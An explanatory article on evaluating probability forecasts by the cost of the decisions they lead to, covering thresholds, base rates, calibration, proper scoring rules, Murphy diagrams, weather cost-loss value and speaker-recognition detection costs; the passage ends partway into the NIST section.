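# Judging calibrated probabilities by the cost of the decisions they lead to, over a range of base rates

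## From a probability to a decision: costs, base rates and calibration

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour or whether a borrower will default. Statisticians have proposed ways to grade these forecasts since at least 1950, when Glenn Brier published what is now called the Brier score. Grading is difficult because a single outcome cannot show that a forecast of 30 percent was wrong, and nobody can observe a "true" probability to compare it with.

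One way around the difficulty is to judge a forecaster by the decisions people make with its forecasts, such as whether to salt a road or take a biopsy. A forecaster is useful if acting on its probabilities keeps the cost of wrong decisions low over many cases. Its score then also depends on how much each kind of error costs the user and how common the event is in the user's setting.

### The decision threshold

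Take the simplest decision, between acting and not acting. Acting when the event does not happen is a false alarm and costs F. Failing to act when it does happen is a miss and costs M. Right decisions cost nothing. If the forecaster's stated probability, q, is correct, then acting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F and holding back has an expected cost of q × M. Acting is at least as good when

q × M ≥ (1 − q) × F, that is, when q ≥ F / (F + M).

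The fraction on the right is the cost ratio, c. If q can be taken at face value, c is also the decision threshold, the stated probability at or above which acting has the lower expected cost. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, c is 0.5. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, c is 1/11, or about 0.091.

A low threshold means acting on things that will probably not happen. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). Elkan proved that the four costs, one for each pairing of decision and outcome, affect the decision only through a single number, provided each error costs more than the right decision would have. We can therefore set the cost of right decisions to zero without changing which decision is best, as long as F and M stand for how much more the wrong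 decision costs than the right one in the same circumstances.

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the trade-off with mammography. A radiologist who orders further tests whenever the probability of cancer reaches 0.05 might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. With a threshold of 0.02, the figures might be 95 and 50. By the formula, the 0.05 threshold suits someone who thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless alarm, and the 0.02 threshold suits someone who thinks it is 49 times as bad. But the 15 extra cancers are out of 100 women with cancer, while the 30 extra alarms are out of 100 healthy women, who are far more numerous. If 5 women in 100 have cancer, lowering the threshold brings 38 needless alarms for each extra cancer found. If only 1 in 100 has it and the radiologist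 still flags the same images, there would be 198 needless alarms for each extra cancer found.

### How the base rate moves the threshold

The base rate, or prior, is the probability of the event before anyone takes the forecaster's evidence into account. Its symbol is π. The evidence enters through the likelihood ratio, L, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule joins the two, most simply in odds, where a probability p becomes p / (1 − p):

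q / (1 − q) = π / (1 − π) × L.

Posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The threshold c, written as odds, is F / M. Acting therefore has the lower expected cost when

L ≥ (1 − π) / π × F / M.

Swets and colleagues credit this formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 in the theory of detecting electronic signals. Costs and base rate enter the formula only as a single product, so dividing the odds of the event by ten raises the threshold for evidence exactly as much as multiplying the cost of a false alarm by ten. Ferrer (2022) applies this to evaluation in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*. When a system's cost is measured relative to the cost of the best decision made without evidence, all combinations of priors and costs with the same product amount to the same test. An evaluator can fold the costs into a single "effective prior" and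 then treat both errors as equally bad.

Costs and base rates often favor opposite decisions. When inspecting aircraft wings, a missed crack endangers lives while a false alarm costs money, which is a reason to report a crack on slight evidence. But cracks are also very rare, which is a reason to require strong evidence. Without a calculation, inspectors have to guess how much evidence to require. Swets and colleagues report that when the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases in the 1970s, the technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100 percent.

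Suppose a detector is right 90 percent of the time, both when the event is present and when it is absent. A positive report is then nine times as probable with the event as without it (0.9 against 0.1), so its likelihood ratio is 9. The likelihood ratio of a negative report is 1/9. At a prior of 0.5, the prior odds are 1, so a positive report raises the odds to 9 and the probability to 0.90. After the same report, the probability is 0.50 at a prior of 0.1 and 0.083 at a prior of 0.01. If a miss again costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 0.091, so a positive report justifies acting at a prior of 0.1 but not at 0.01. The table gives the average cost per case of three policies, in units of the cost of a false alarm.

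| Prior | Probability after a positive report | Probability after a negative report | Cost of acting on positive reports only | Cost of always acting | Cost of never acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.012 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.0011 | 0.109 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

At a prior of 0.01, a user who follows the detector does worse than one who ignores it and never acts. At a prior of 0.5, following the detector is worse than always acting, because even a negative report leaves a probability of 0.10, which is still above the threshold. With these costs, the detector is worth following only at priors between about 0.011 and 0.47. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives such limits for medical tests. Below the "testing" threshold, a doctor should withhold treatment without running the test, and above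 the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without running it.

Real tests have been used beyond such limits without adjustment. Swets and colleagues describe how manufacturers of HIV blood tests chose cutoffs for screening donated blood and kept them when doctors began using the tests for diagnosis. The estimated number of infected people per 100,000 was 30 among low-risk blood donors, 150 among military recruits and 45,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If both errors cost the same in every group, the likelihood ratio at which a result should count as positive falls from about 3,000 to near 1 across that range. The cutoffs of three widely used tests were 0.40, 1.15 and 1.20.

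Those cutoffs may have been reasonable for blood banks. At 30 infections per 100,000, a cutoff of 1.20 is right if passing an infected pint is about 2,800 times as bad as discarding a clean one, which someone might well believe. That ratio is much harder to defend when a false alarm means telling a healthy person that they have HIV. In one workforce with a prior of 0.003, the probability of infection after positive results on both a screening and a confirmatory test was only 0.13.

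### Calibration belongs to a population

A user who compares q with c relies on the forecaster being calibrated, which means that the event happens in a fraction q of the cases given probability q. In the weather example in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982), it should rain on 30 percent of the days for which the forecaster said 30 percent. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) points out that if a system is calibrated, no other way of using its output has a lower expected cost than applying the threshold to it directly.

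The guarantee holds only for a population in which the stated probabilities match the frequencies. Suppose the 90 percent detector was tested at a prior of 0.5 and programmed to output 0.90 for a positive report and 0.10 for a negative one, so that it is calibrated for that population. In a population with a prior of 0.1, the event happens in half of the cases marked 0.90 and in about 1 percent of those marked 0.10. The detector's discrimination, meaning how well its outputs separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not, is unchanged, but its stated probabilities are no longer correct.

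Elkan gives a correction equivalent to multiplying the stated odds by the new prior odds and dividing by the old prior odds. For the detector's 0.90, this reduces the odds from 9 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.50. The correction assumes label shift, a change in the base rate that leaves the distribution of evidence within each class unchanged. If the new hospital also has sicker patients or a different scanner, the formula corrects only part of the error.

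*Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men* reports on a risk model built on men in Heidelberg, 46 percent of whom had significant cancer, and tested at a London hospital where the figure was 29 percent. The model overestimated risk in London, which the researchers attributed mainly to the difference in prevalence. If that difference was the whole cause, a predicted risk of 50 percent should have been 32 percent in London. Errors of that size matter for patients near a decision threshold, because a doctor who offers biopsies above a given risk will perform many needless ones if the model overestimates risk.

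Populations also change over time in the same place. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite models of acute kidney injury that researchers developed on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and whose performance they tracked to 2012. The models still ranked patients about equally well, but they increasingly overstated the risk as the incidence of the injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 percent. The patients were also older by then and took different drugs, so the base rate was probably not the only thing that changed.

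However, calibration alone is weak evidence that a forecaster is useful. Dawid noted that a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain, the base rate, is calibrated. Anyone who already knows the base rate learns nothing from this uninformed forecaster. Users whose threshold for acting is below the base rate will act every day, and those with a higher threshold will never act. A useful forecaster must lead to decisions that cost less than these.

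Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for probabilities to be useful, and the stale detector partly supports them. Suppose it keeps its old labels of 0.90 and 0.10 at a prior of 0.1. For a user whose misses cost three times as much as false alarms, the threshold for acting is 0.25. Counting the less costly error as 1, this user's average cost per case is 0.12 with the detector and 0.30 with the uninformed forecaster. For a second user, whose false alarms cost three times as much as misses, the threshold is 0.75. This user also acts on every "0.90", although the event happens in only half of those cases, so the average cost is 0.28 with the detector and 0.10 with the uninformed forecaster. Compared with the uninformed forecaster, the same labels at the same base rate cut the first user's cost by more than half and nearly triple the second's. Relabelling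 the positive reports as 0.50 would remove the harm to the second user without changing the first user's decisions.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Most evaluations condense a forecaster's record into a single score. A scoring rule sets a penalty for each stated probability once the outcome is known, and the score is the average penalty. In the definition of Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, a rule is proper if forecasters who believe p can expect the lowest penalty by stating p. It is strictly proper if every other statement has a higher expected penalty. (Part of the literature flips the sign and rewards high scores, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes.)

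Some natural-looking penalties encourage people to report a probability they don't believe. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the reported probability q and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 then expects a penalty of 0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is smallest when they claim certainty by reporting q = 1.

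Squaring the distance cures this. The Brier score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. A forecaster who believes p expects to pay

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest at q = p and nowhere else. The logarithmic score, −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not, is strictly proper as well. The two differ most in their treatment of confident mistakes. Nobody can lose more than 1 on a single Brier forecast, while a forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens has an infinite logarithmic penalty. Both are in everyday use: the forecasting site Good Judgment Open grades its participants by the Brier score and its rival Metaculus by the logarithmic one.

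Neither formula includes a decision, but both are closely linked to decisions. Any decision problem with known costs gives rise to a proper penalty, as Dawid and Musio prove in two lines. Let a(q) be the action with the lowest expected cost for someone who believes q, and let the penalty for stating q be the actual cost of a(q). If a forecaster believes p and states q, the expected penalty is the expected cost of a(q) under p. This cannot be lower than the expected cost of a(p) under p, because a(p) is by definition the action with the lowest expected cost under p. The forecaster therefore cannot reduce the expected penalty by stating a probability other than p.

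The argument allows any number of possible actions, including ordering another test or declining to decide. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) bases a family of measures for systems that report their own uncertainty on the same inequality. *Properization* (2018) uses it to make improper rules proper, by replacing each stated probability with the report that would minimise the expected penalty for someone who believed that probability. When applied to the plain distance above, this method rounds every probability to 0 or 1, so the score becomes a count of wrong yes-or-no decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

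That count is proper but not strictly proper, and the same is true of the cost of any single choice between acting and not acting. With a threshold of 0.091, stating 0.10 or 0.90 leads to the same action and so to the same penalty, whatever the forecaster believes. As Ferrer and Ramos observe, two forecasters can therefore tie at one operating point (a combination of a prior and two error costs) and differ widely at another. A score that reflects every difference in q has to use more than one threshold.

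Conversely, every proper scoring rule is the cost of the best action in some decision problem. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) includes a proof, which it calls somewhat trivial, that treats announcing a probability as the action and the score as its cost. This shows that a decision problem exists, but doesn't identify one that a doctor or road manager faces. The result for yes-or-no events is more informative, because the Brier and logarithmic scores are both averages of the costs of acting or not acting, taken over all thresholds between 0 and 1.

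At a prior of 0.1, the stale detector and the uninformed forecaster, which always states 0.10, both give probability 0.90 to the actual outcome in 90 percent of cases and 0.10 in the rest. Both therefore have a Brier score of 0.09 and a logarithmic score of 0.325, but a user with a threshold of 0.25 should want the detector and a user with a threshold of 0.75 should refuse it. To choose between the two forecasters, an evaluator has to know something about the users, and that knowledge is usually incomplete. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) includes this uncertainty in its problem statement, with one parameter for the relative cost of the two errors and a probability distribution over the populations where a model might be used. An evaluator who cannot name a single threshold must still decide which thresholds to consider and how much weight to give each.

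## Weather warnings: one forecast for users with different costs

A weather service issues the same forecast to users with very different thresholds for acting. A 10 percent chance of frost may be enough for a fruit grower to protect the trees but far too low for a builder to postpone a job. Forecasters rarely know what errors cost their users. Since the 1920s, meteorologists have worked on how to judge a forecast by its value to a range of users.

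### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists usually describe the user's decision with two amounts. Protecting against bad weather costs C, whether or not it arrives. A user who does not protect loses L if it arrives and nothing if it doesn't. At a stated probability of q, the expected loss without protection is q × L, so the user should protect when q × L exceeds C, or equivalently when q exceeds C/L.

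This is the earlier threshold rule written in terms of C and L. Protecting when the bad weather doesn't come costs C more than not protecting. Failing to protect when it does come costs L instead of C, which is L − C more. These extra costs add up to L, so the cost ratio c is C/L. If gritting a road costs an eighth of the loss from untreated ice, the road manager should grit whenever the probability of ice is above 0.125.

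Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, traces the model to 1922, when Ångström and Bilham each derived a version for forecasts without probabilities. Thompson reintroduced it in 1950 as a consequence of his "principle of calculated risk". That same year, Gringorten used an equivalent model to argue that forecasters should state probabilities and leave the decisions to users. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that checking weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because people could not agree on a scale for how good a forecast was. Thompson and Brier published the C/L rule for repeated decisions in 1955, and in 1966 Allan Murphy connected it to Brier's score.

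Wilks's example of a calibrated forecaster illustrates the case for publishing probabilities. The forecaster states probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 for an event with a base rate of 0.3. A second service has the same information but issues only a warning or no warning. It could warn whenever the probability is at least 0.3, which happens on 45 percent of days, or only when it is at least 0.5, which happens on 30 percent of days. We can calculate the average daily cost to four users, as a fraction of L, from his figures.

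| User's C/L | No forecast (always or never protecting, whichever is cheaper) | Probabilities | Warnings at 0.3 or more | Warnings at 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.081 | 0.118 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.178 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.238 | 0.261 | 0.238 |
| 0.8 | 0.300 | 0.291 | 0.396 | 0.328 |

The warnings are as useful as the probabilities only to a user whose C/L equals the probability at which the service warns. The user with a ratio of 0.1 would do better to protect every day than to follow the stricter warnings, and the user with a ratio of 0.8 would do better to ignore both kinds. Thompson noted in 1952 that unless warnings are perfect, there are always some users who would do better to ignore them. Wilks objects that a forecaster who issues such warnings is in effect making the decision without knowing what it costs anyone.

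Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* reports the same pattern in forecasts by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The forecasts were for more than 1 mm of rain in 24 hours, made five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02. ECMWF's single forecast helped only users with a C/L between about 0.2 and 0.6. ECMWF also produced an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. The share of these forecasts that predict an event is its stated probability. The ensemble was more valuable than the single forecast to every user and helped a much wider range of them.

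### The Brier score as an average over users

Suppose L is 1 for everyone and users' cost ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A user with cost ratio c then loses c on a false alarm and 1 − c on a miss. When the forecaster states q, users with c below q protect and those with c above q do not.

If the event happens, the users with c above q have made a mistake, and each pays 1 − c. Their average cost is the integral of 1 − c from q to 1:

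∫(q→1) (1 − c) dc = (1 − q)² / 2.

If the event does not happen, the users with c below q have made a mistake, and each pays c:

∫(0→q) c dc = q² / 2.

These are the two Brier penalties divided by two, so the cost of wrong decisions, averaged over evenly spread users, is half the Brier score. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) states that every threshold needs a weight of 2 to give the full score. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses the same costs but omits the factor of one half, equating the average with the Brier score itself. This slip doesn't change which of two forecasters does better, but it doubles the estimated cost when a score is converted into money. Wilks's imaginary forecaster has a Brier score of 0.119, so evenly spread users pay on average about 6 percent of L more than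 they would with perfect forecasts.

The function that specifies how much each threshold counts is the threshold weight. A weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit towards both ends of the range, gives the logarithmic score. If the event happens, the factor 1 − c cancels and the total is

∫(q→1) (1 − c) / (c(1 − c)) dc = ∫(q→1) dc / c = −ln q.

If the event does not happen, c cancels instead and the integral of 1/(1 − c) from 0 to q is −ln(1 − q). Flores and colleagues point out that this amounts to spreading the weight evenly over the log-odds of c. (Since costs and base rates enter a decision only through their product, one can also write the logarithmic score as a sum over priors, as researchers in speaker recognition do.)

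Under the logarithmic score, users whose odds of c lie between 1 to 100 and 1 to 10 count as much as users between 1 to 10 and 1 to 1. Under the Brier score, the second group counts five times as much as the first. Suppose a forecaster lowers the probability of a flood from 0.01 to 0.001 and the flood then happens. Only users with thresholds between those two probabilities change their decision. The Brier penalty rises from 0.980 to 0.998, and the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 6.9. The Brier score is suitable if almost nobody acts on a risk of 1 in 500, but someone responsible for a dam might well act on it.

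The score for an even spread of users also depends on which amount of money is assumed to be the same for everyone. The derivation gave everyone the same loss L and let the cost of protection vary. If protection instead costs everyone 1 and the losses vary, a user with cost ratio c stands to lose 1/c. The same even spread then produces a weight of 1/c, because users with low cost ratios have more to lose. If timely protection saves everyone the same amount, L − C, the weight is 1/(1 − c).

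| Threshold weight | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Brier) | (1 − q)² | q² |
| 1/(c(1 − c)) (logarithmic) | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) |
| 1/c | −ln q − (1 − q) | q |
| 1/(1 − c) | 1 − q | −ln(1 − q) − q |

The last two rows add up to the logarithmic score. All four scores are strictly proper, so forecasters have no reason to misreport under any of them. The choice between them therefore has to depend on who the users are and what they stand to lose.

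### Every proper score has a threshold weight

Any weight function that is never negative gives a proper score this way, because the cost of a single yes-or-no decision is a proper penalty and a sum of proper penalties is proper. Conversely, every proper score for yes-or-no events, apart from some irregular cases, comes from a weight function over thresholds.

For smooth scores the proof is short. Let the penalty for stating x be a(x) if the event happens and b(x) if it does not. A forecaster who believes q expects to pay q × a(x) + (1 − q) × b(x). If the score is proper, this is lowest at x = q, so its slope there is zero:

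q × a′(q) + (1 − q) × b′(q) = 0.

It follows that b′(q)/q equals −a′(q)/(1 − q). Call this common value w(q). Assuming that a forecaster who is certain and right pays nothing, we can recover the penalties by integration:

a(q) = ∫(q→1) (1 − c) w(c) dc and b(q) = ∫(0→q) c w(c) dc.

These are the costs of the users who made a mistake, weighted by w. The weight cannot be negative. For a forecaster who believes the probability is q, the slope of the expected penalty at a forecast x is w(x) × (x − q), so where the weight is negative, moving the forecast further from q would reduce the expected penalty. If the weight is zero over an interval containing q, the forecaster can report any value in that interval without changing the expected penalty, and the score is proper but not strictly proper.

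Three works established this result. Shuford, Albert and Massengill were the first to write proper scores as an integral, in 1966, according to Flores and colleagues. In 1971 Savage interpreted the variable of integration as a rate of substitution, meaning how much of one thing someone would trade for another. In 1989 Schervish recognised the integral as a sum over two-choice decisions with different cost ratios, which gave the weight its practical meaning.

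Savage also showed how to build each proper score from a convex function, though he called his treatment "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery (2004) gave a rigorous version in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. It covers somewhat more scores than Schervish's theorem because it does not require his continuity conditions. The convex function is an honest forecaster's expected penalty with its sign reversed. For smooth scores, the second derivative of this function is the threshold weight in Schervish's theorem. For example, an honest forecaster who believes p expects a Brier penalty of p(1 − p). Reversing the sign and differentiating twice gives 2, the weight found above.

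### Murphy diagrams

An evaluator who does not want to choose a weight can instead show the cost at every threshold. Ehm and colleagues proposed plotting a forecaster's average cost against the threshold c and named the plot a Murphy diagram. The area under the curve is half the Brier score, and other proper scores are weighted areas under the same curve. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that if one forecaster's curve lies below another's at every threshold, the first forecaster is better under every proper score.

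An evaluator can compare two forecasters across all thresholds by checking only a finite number of them. Users whose thresholds lie between two neighbouring stated probabilities all make the same decisions, so their average cost is a straight line in c. It is therefore enough to compare the forecasters at the ends of each straight piece.

When the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weight. At a base rate of 0.1, the stale detector, with its labels of 0.90 and 0.10, leads to the same decisions as the uninformed forecaster for thresholds below 0.1 and above 0.9. At a threshold c between those values, the detector's average cost is 0.01 + 0.08c and the uninformed forecaster's is 0.10 − 0.10c. The lines cross at c = 0.5. The detector has the lower average cost below that threshold and the higher one above it, and the difference is the same size at equal distances on either side.

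This explains why the two tie on both the Brier and the logarithmic score. Both scores give a threshold of 0.2 the same weight as 0.8, and 0.3 the same weight as 0.7, so the detector's advantage on one side cancels its disadvantage on the other. Unequal weights break the tie. The detector does better than the uninformed forecaster with a weight of 1/c (0.177 against 0.230) and worse with a weight of 1/(1 − c) (0.149 against 0.095). *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), which compares official and automated thunderstorm forecasts by Murphy diagram, notes that whenever two forecasters' curves cross, one can construct two proper scores that rank them in opposite orders.

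If the likely users all have thresholds on one side of the crossing, the diagram shows which forecast is better for all of them, and no weighting is needed. Otherwise somebody has to decide whose costs matter more. The diagram also does not show why a curve is high. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, which uses it on solar flare forecasts, cautions that badly calibrated forecasts rank lower in it but that other plots are needed to identify what is wrong with them.

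Weather services still use and extend the method. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, adapted it at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology to forecasts of when something will happen, such as a river reaching flood level. This is difficult because a seven-day forecast may contain no flood, in which case the predicted time is known only to be later than seven days.

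### Measuring against the base rate

Scores from different places or for different events are not directly comparable. The uninformed forecaster, who knows only the base rate π, has an expected Brier score of π(1 − π). That is 0.25 for an event that happens half the time and 0.0099 for one that happens 1 percent of the time. An uninformed forecaster of a rare storm therefore scores far better than Wilks's skilful forecaster of a common event, whose score is 0.119. The logarithmic score has the same problem. The uninformed forecaster's expected penalty is 0.693 at a base rate of 50 percent and 0.056 at 1 percent.

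In a Murphy diagram, the uninformed forecaster's curve is a triangle. Users with c below π always protect, and false alarms cost them c(1 − π) on average. Users with c above π never protect, and misses cost them π(1 − c) on average. The two lines meet at c = π, at a height of π(1 − π). The triangle is low for a rare event, so even useless forecasts of it have small costs.

The usual remedy is to measure how much of the avoidable cost a forecast removes. For a single user, this is the relative economic value:

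V = (cost without a forecast − cost with the forecast) / (cost without a forecast − cost with perfect forecasts).

"Without a forecast" means always or never protecting, whichever is cheaper given the base rate. A perfect forecaster has a value of 1 and the uninformed forecaster a value of 0. If the value is negative, the user would be better off ignoring the forecast. V also equals 1 minus the ratio of the height of the forecaster's Murphy curve to the height of the triangle at the same threshold. Murphy appears to have been the first to define such a measure, in 1977, but Wilks writes that nobody seems to have used it until he and Richardson rediscovered it around 2000.

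The value is highest for the user whose C/L equals the base rate. To see this for yes-or-no warnings, let h be the share of events that the service warned of and f the share of non-events for which it warned anyway. Dividing the costs as in the definition gives

V = (1 − f) − (1 − h) × π/(1 − π) × (1 − c)/c, if c is at most π;

V = h − f × (1 − π)/π × c/(1 − c), if c is at least π.

The first expression rises with c and the second falls, so the peak is at c = π, where both reduce to h − f. At that point, always protecting and never protecting cost the same, so the base rate doesn't help the user decide and the forecast adds the most value. With calibrated probabilities, each user can pick the threshold that suits them best. The value curve is then the highest of many curves at each c, and since they all peak at c = π, it peaks there too.

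For the 90 percent detector, h − f is 0.8 at any base rate, but which users benefit depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 0.1, V is positive for users whose C/L is between 0.012 and 0.50, the probabilities of the event after a negative and a positive report. Users outside that range would make the same decision whatever the detector reported.

Meteorologists summarise the value for all users with the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to π(1 − π). By the integral above, it is the total saving of users with equal losses and evenly spread cost-loss ratios, as a fraction of what perfect forecasts would save them. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, attribute this result to Murphy's 1966 paper but describe the skill score as the average of V over all cost-loss ratios, which is not quite the same. A ratio of total savings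 gives more weight to users near the peak of the triangle, who have the most to save. In Wilks's example, the plain average of V is 0.35 and the Brier skill score is 0.43.

Palmer and Richardson use the result to explain one of ECMWF's headline measures, the continuous ranked probability score. For a forecast of a quantity such as daily rainfall, this score is the sum of the Brier scores for all the yes-or-no questions of the form "Will it be more than this amount?" It therefore averages over events as well as users. ECMWF's skill by this measure roughly doubled in 15 years. Palmer and Richardson reason that if perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion, an increase in skill from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the savings from €10 billion to €20 billion.

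That reasoning holds only if users are spread evenly over all cost-loss ratios, and real users probably aren't. Richardson collected the ratios that a few studies had estimated, which were 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads. All are in the lowest eighth of the range. These are only a handful of cases, but low ratios are to be expected in general because protection that costs nearly as much as the damage is seldom worth having.

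For rare events the difference is large. Richardson examined five-day ensemble forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which happened about 2 percent of the time. The Brier skill score was only 0.06, but the value reached about 0.6 for users with a low C/L. The triangle explains most of this gap, because at a base rate of 0.02 nearly four fifths of its area is for users with a C/L above 0.125. These users would almost never protect against such a rare event, so forecasts can save them little, and the studies Richardson collected include no such users. An evaluator who trusts those studies could leave them out and score only a limited range of thresholds, as researchers in breast cancer prevention have done.

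### Machine-learned forecasts by economic value

Developers of machine-learned weather models now use relative economic value as well. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, started from Aardvark Weather, a neural network that makes a single forecast directly from raw observations. They turned this into an ensemble by adding learned noise where the network reads the observations and by randomly switching off parts of the network that computes how the weather develops. They ran seven versions of the first step, each with seven versions of the second, to produce 49 forecasts.

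They then compared the ensemble with the original single forecast on six variables, including temperature, wind and pressure. An event occurred when a variable was above its local 90th percentile or below its 10th, so each event had a base rate of about 0.1. Averaged over the six variables, the ensemble's peak value was 0.17 to 0.31 higher than the single forecast's, depending on how far ahead they forecast. The gap widened as the forecasts looked further ahead because the single forecast lost value faster. Ten days ahead, the peak value was 0.32 for the ensemble and 0.07 for the single forecast.

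Some of this gain would come from any switch to probabilities, as in Wilks's table. Palmer and Richardson note that adding a spread based on past errors also makes a single forecast more valuable, although ECMWF's ensemble was still better several days ahead. The new ensemble is also well behind ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Its continuous ranked probability score was 71 percent worse one day ahead and 9 to 17 percent worse by day 10, so most users would probably do better with ECMWF's forecasts, at least for the first few days. Almeida and colleagues cite other AI ensembles that have surpassed the leading physics-based one in economic value, so this is not a limit of machine learning in general.

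At weather stations, the ensemble improved on the single forecast more for temperature than for wind speed. For temperature, its peak value was 0.20 to 0.32 higher at every lead time. For wind speed, it was 0.10 higher on the first day and only 0.02 to 0.04 higher from the fifth day on, when neither forecast had much value for extreme winds.

Published value curves can use different rules for setting each user's threshold. In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), which evaluates a machine-learned ensemble called GEM-2, users act when the stated probability reaches their C/L. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), on forecasts of extreme rain up to six hours ahead, instead tries every threshold for each user and reports the highest value found. Users could get that value only if they knew how to correct the probabilities, so it hides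 poor calibration. It is also somewhat too high, because the threshold is chosen using the same outcomes as the evaluation.

Taken at face value, the probabilities from the detector with stale labels nearly tripled the cost of errors for the user with a threshold of 0.75, giving a V of −1.8. If an evaluator may pick this user's threshold afterwards, the best choice is one so high that the user never protects, and V becomes 0, which makes harmful forecasts look merely useless. The best-threshold method is reasonable for comparing how much information two models contain, but people who will use the probabilities as published need the face-value figure.

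The models tested in the GEM-2 evaluation also struggled to provide value below a C/L of 0.01 for rain, wind speed and the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface. At such low ratios, always protecting costs very little compared with the loss, so a forecast can save money only by identifying occasions when the event is almost certain not to happen. An ensemble of 50 members cannot distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 100, because in both cases usually no member predicts the event. Richardson found in an idealised study that the Brier skill score improves little beyond 30 to 50 members, but that for an event with a base rate of 0.01 and users concentrated at low ratios, there were gains up to several hundred members. A centre that judged its ensemble by the Brier score alone could conclude that it had enough members and leave these users with poor forecasts.

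An average can also hide large errors on particular days. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) therefore finds, for each forecast, the action with the lowest expected cost according to the ensemble, and compares that expected cost with the cost the user actually incurs. The measure suits a user who has to budget for losses as well as decide when to protect. But a single gap is hard to interpret. If the risk is 10 percent and the user does not protect, the expected cost is 0.1 × L but the actual cost is either 0 or L, so there is a gap every time, even if the forecast probability is exactly right.

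All these evaluations assume that each decision is separate, that protection works completely and that users care only about their average cost. Many real decisions are connected. A builder who postpones pouring concrete today faces the same choice tomorrow, and a fruit grower may have to guard against frost night after night until the harvest. Wilks describes a model of a lettuce crop over 62 days in which the grower should irrigate only if the probability of rain is below a threshold. The threshold depends on the date, the moisture in the soil and the forecast for the following day, so even a single grower can need accurate probabilities at many thresholds in one season.

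## Speaker recognition tests: from one base rate to a range

Everyone who reads a town's rain forecast faces the same base rate, even if their costs differ, but users of speaker recognition can differ in both. A speaker recognition system compares two recordings and estimates how strong the evidence is that the same person is speaking in both. A bank might use one to check callers who claim to be account holders, most of whom are telling the truth. The police might use the same system to look for one suspect in thousands of intercepted calls, almost none of which are his. The developer doesn't know either user's base rate or costs.

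The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the best-known speaker recognition tests since 1996. For more than a decade, it judged every system at a single operating point.

### The detection cost

In each trial of a NIST test, the system receives speech from a known person and a second recording, and has to decide whether the known person is speaking in the second one. Let m be the share of same-speaker trials in which it wrongly answers no (a miss) and f the share of different-speaker trials in which it wrongly answers yes (a false alarm). With M and F again standing for the costs of a miss and a false alarm, NIST's detection cost is

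π × M × m + (1 − π) × F × f.

This is the average cost per case, with a prior π that NIST chooses to represent some application. NIST (2010) warns participants that π is "definitely not the same" as the proportion of same-speaker trials in the test data. Because m and f come from separate sets of trials, an evaluator can apply any prior to the same results. For example, an evaluator can use results from a test in which one trial in ten is a same-speaker trial to estimate the average cost if only one in a thousand were.

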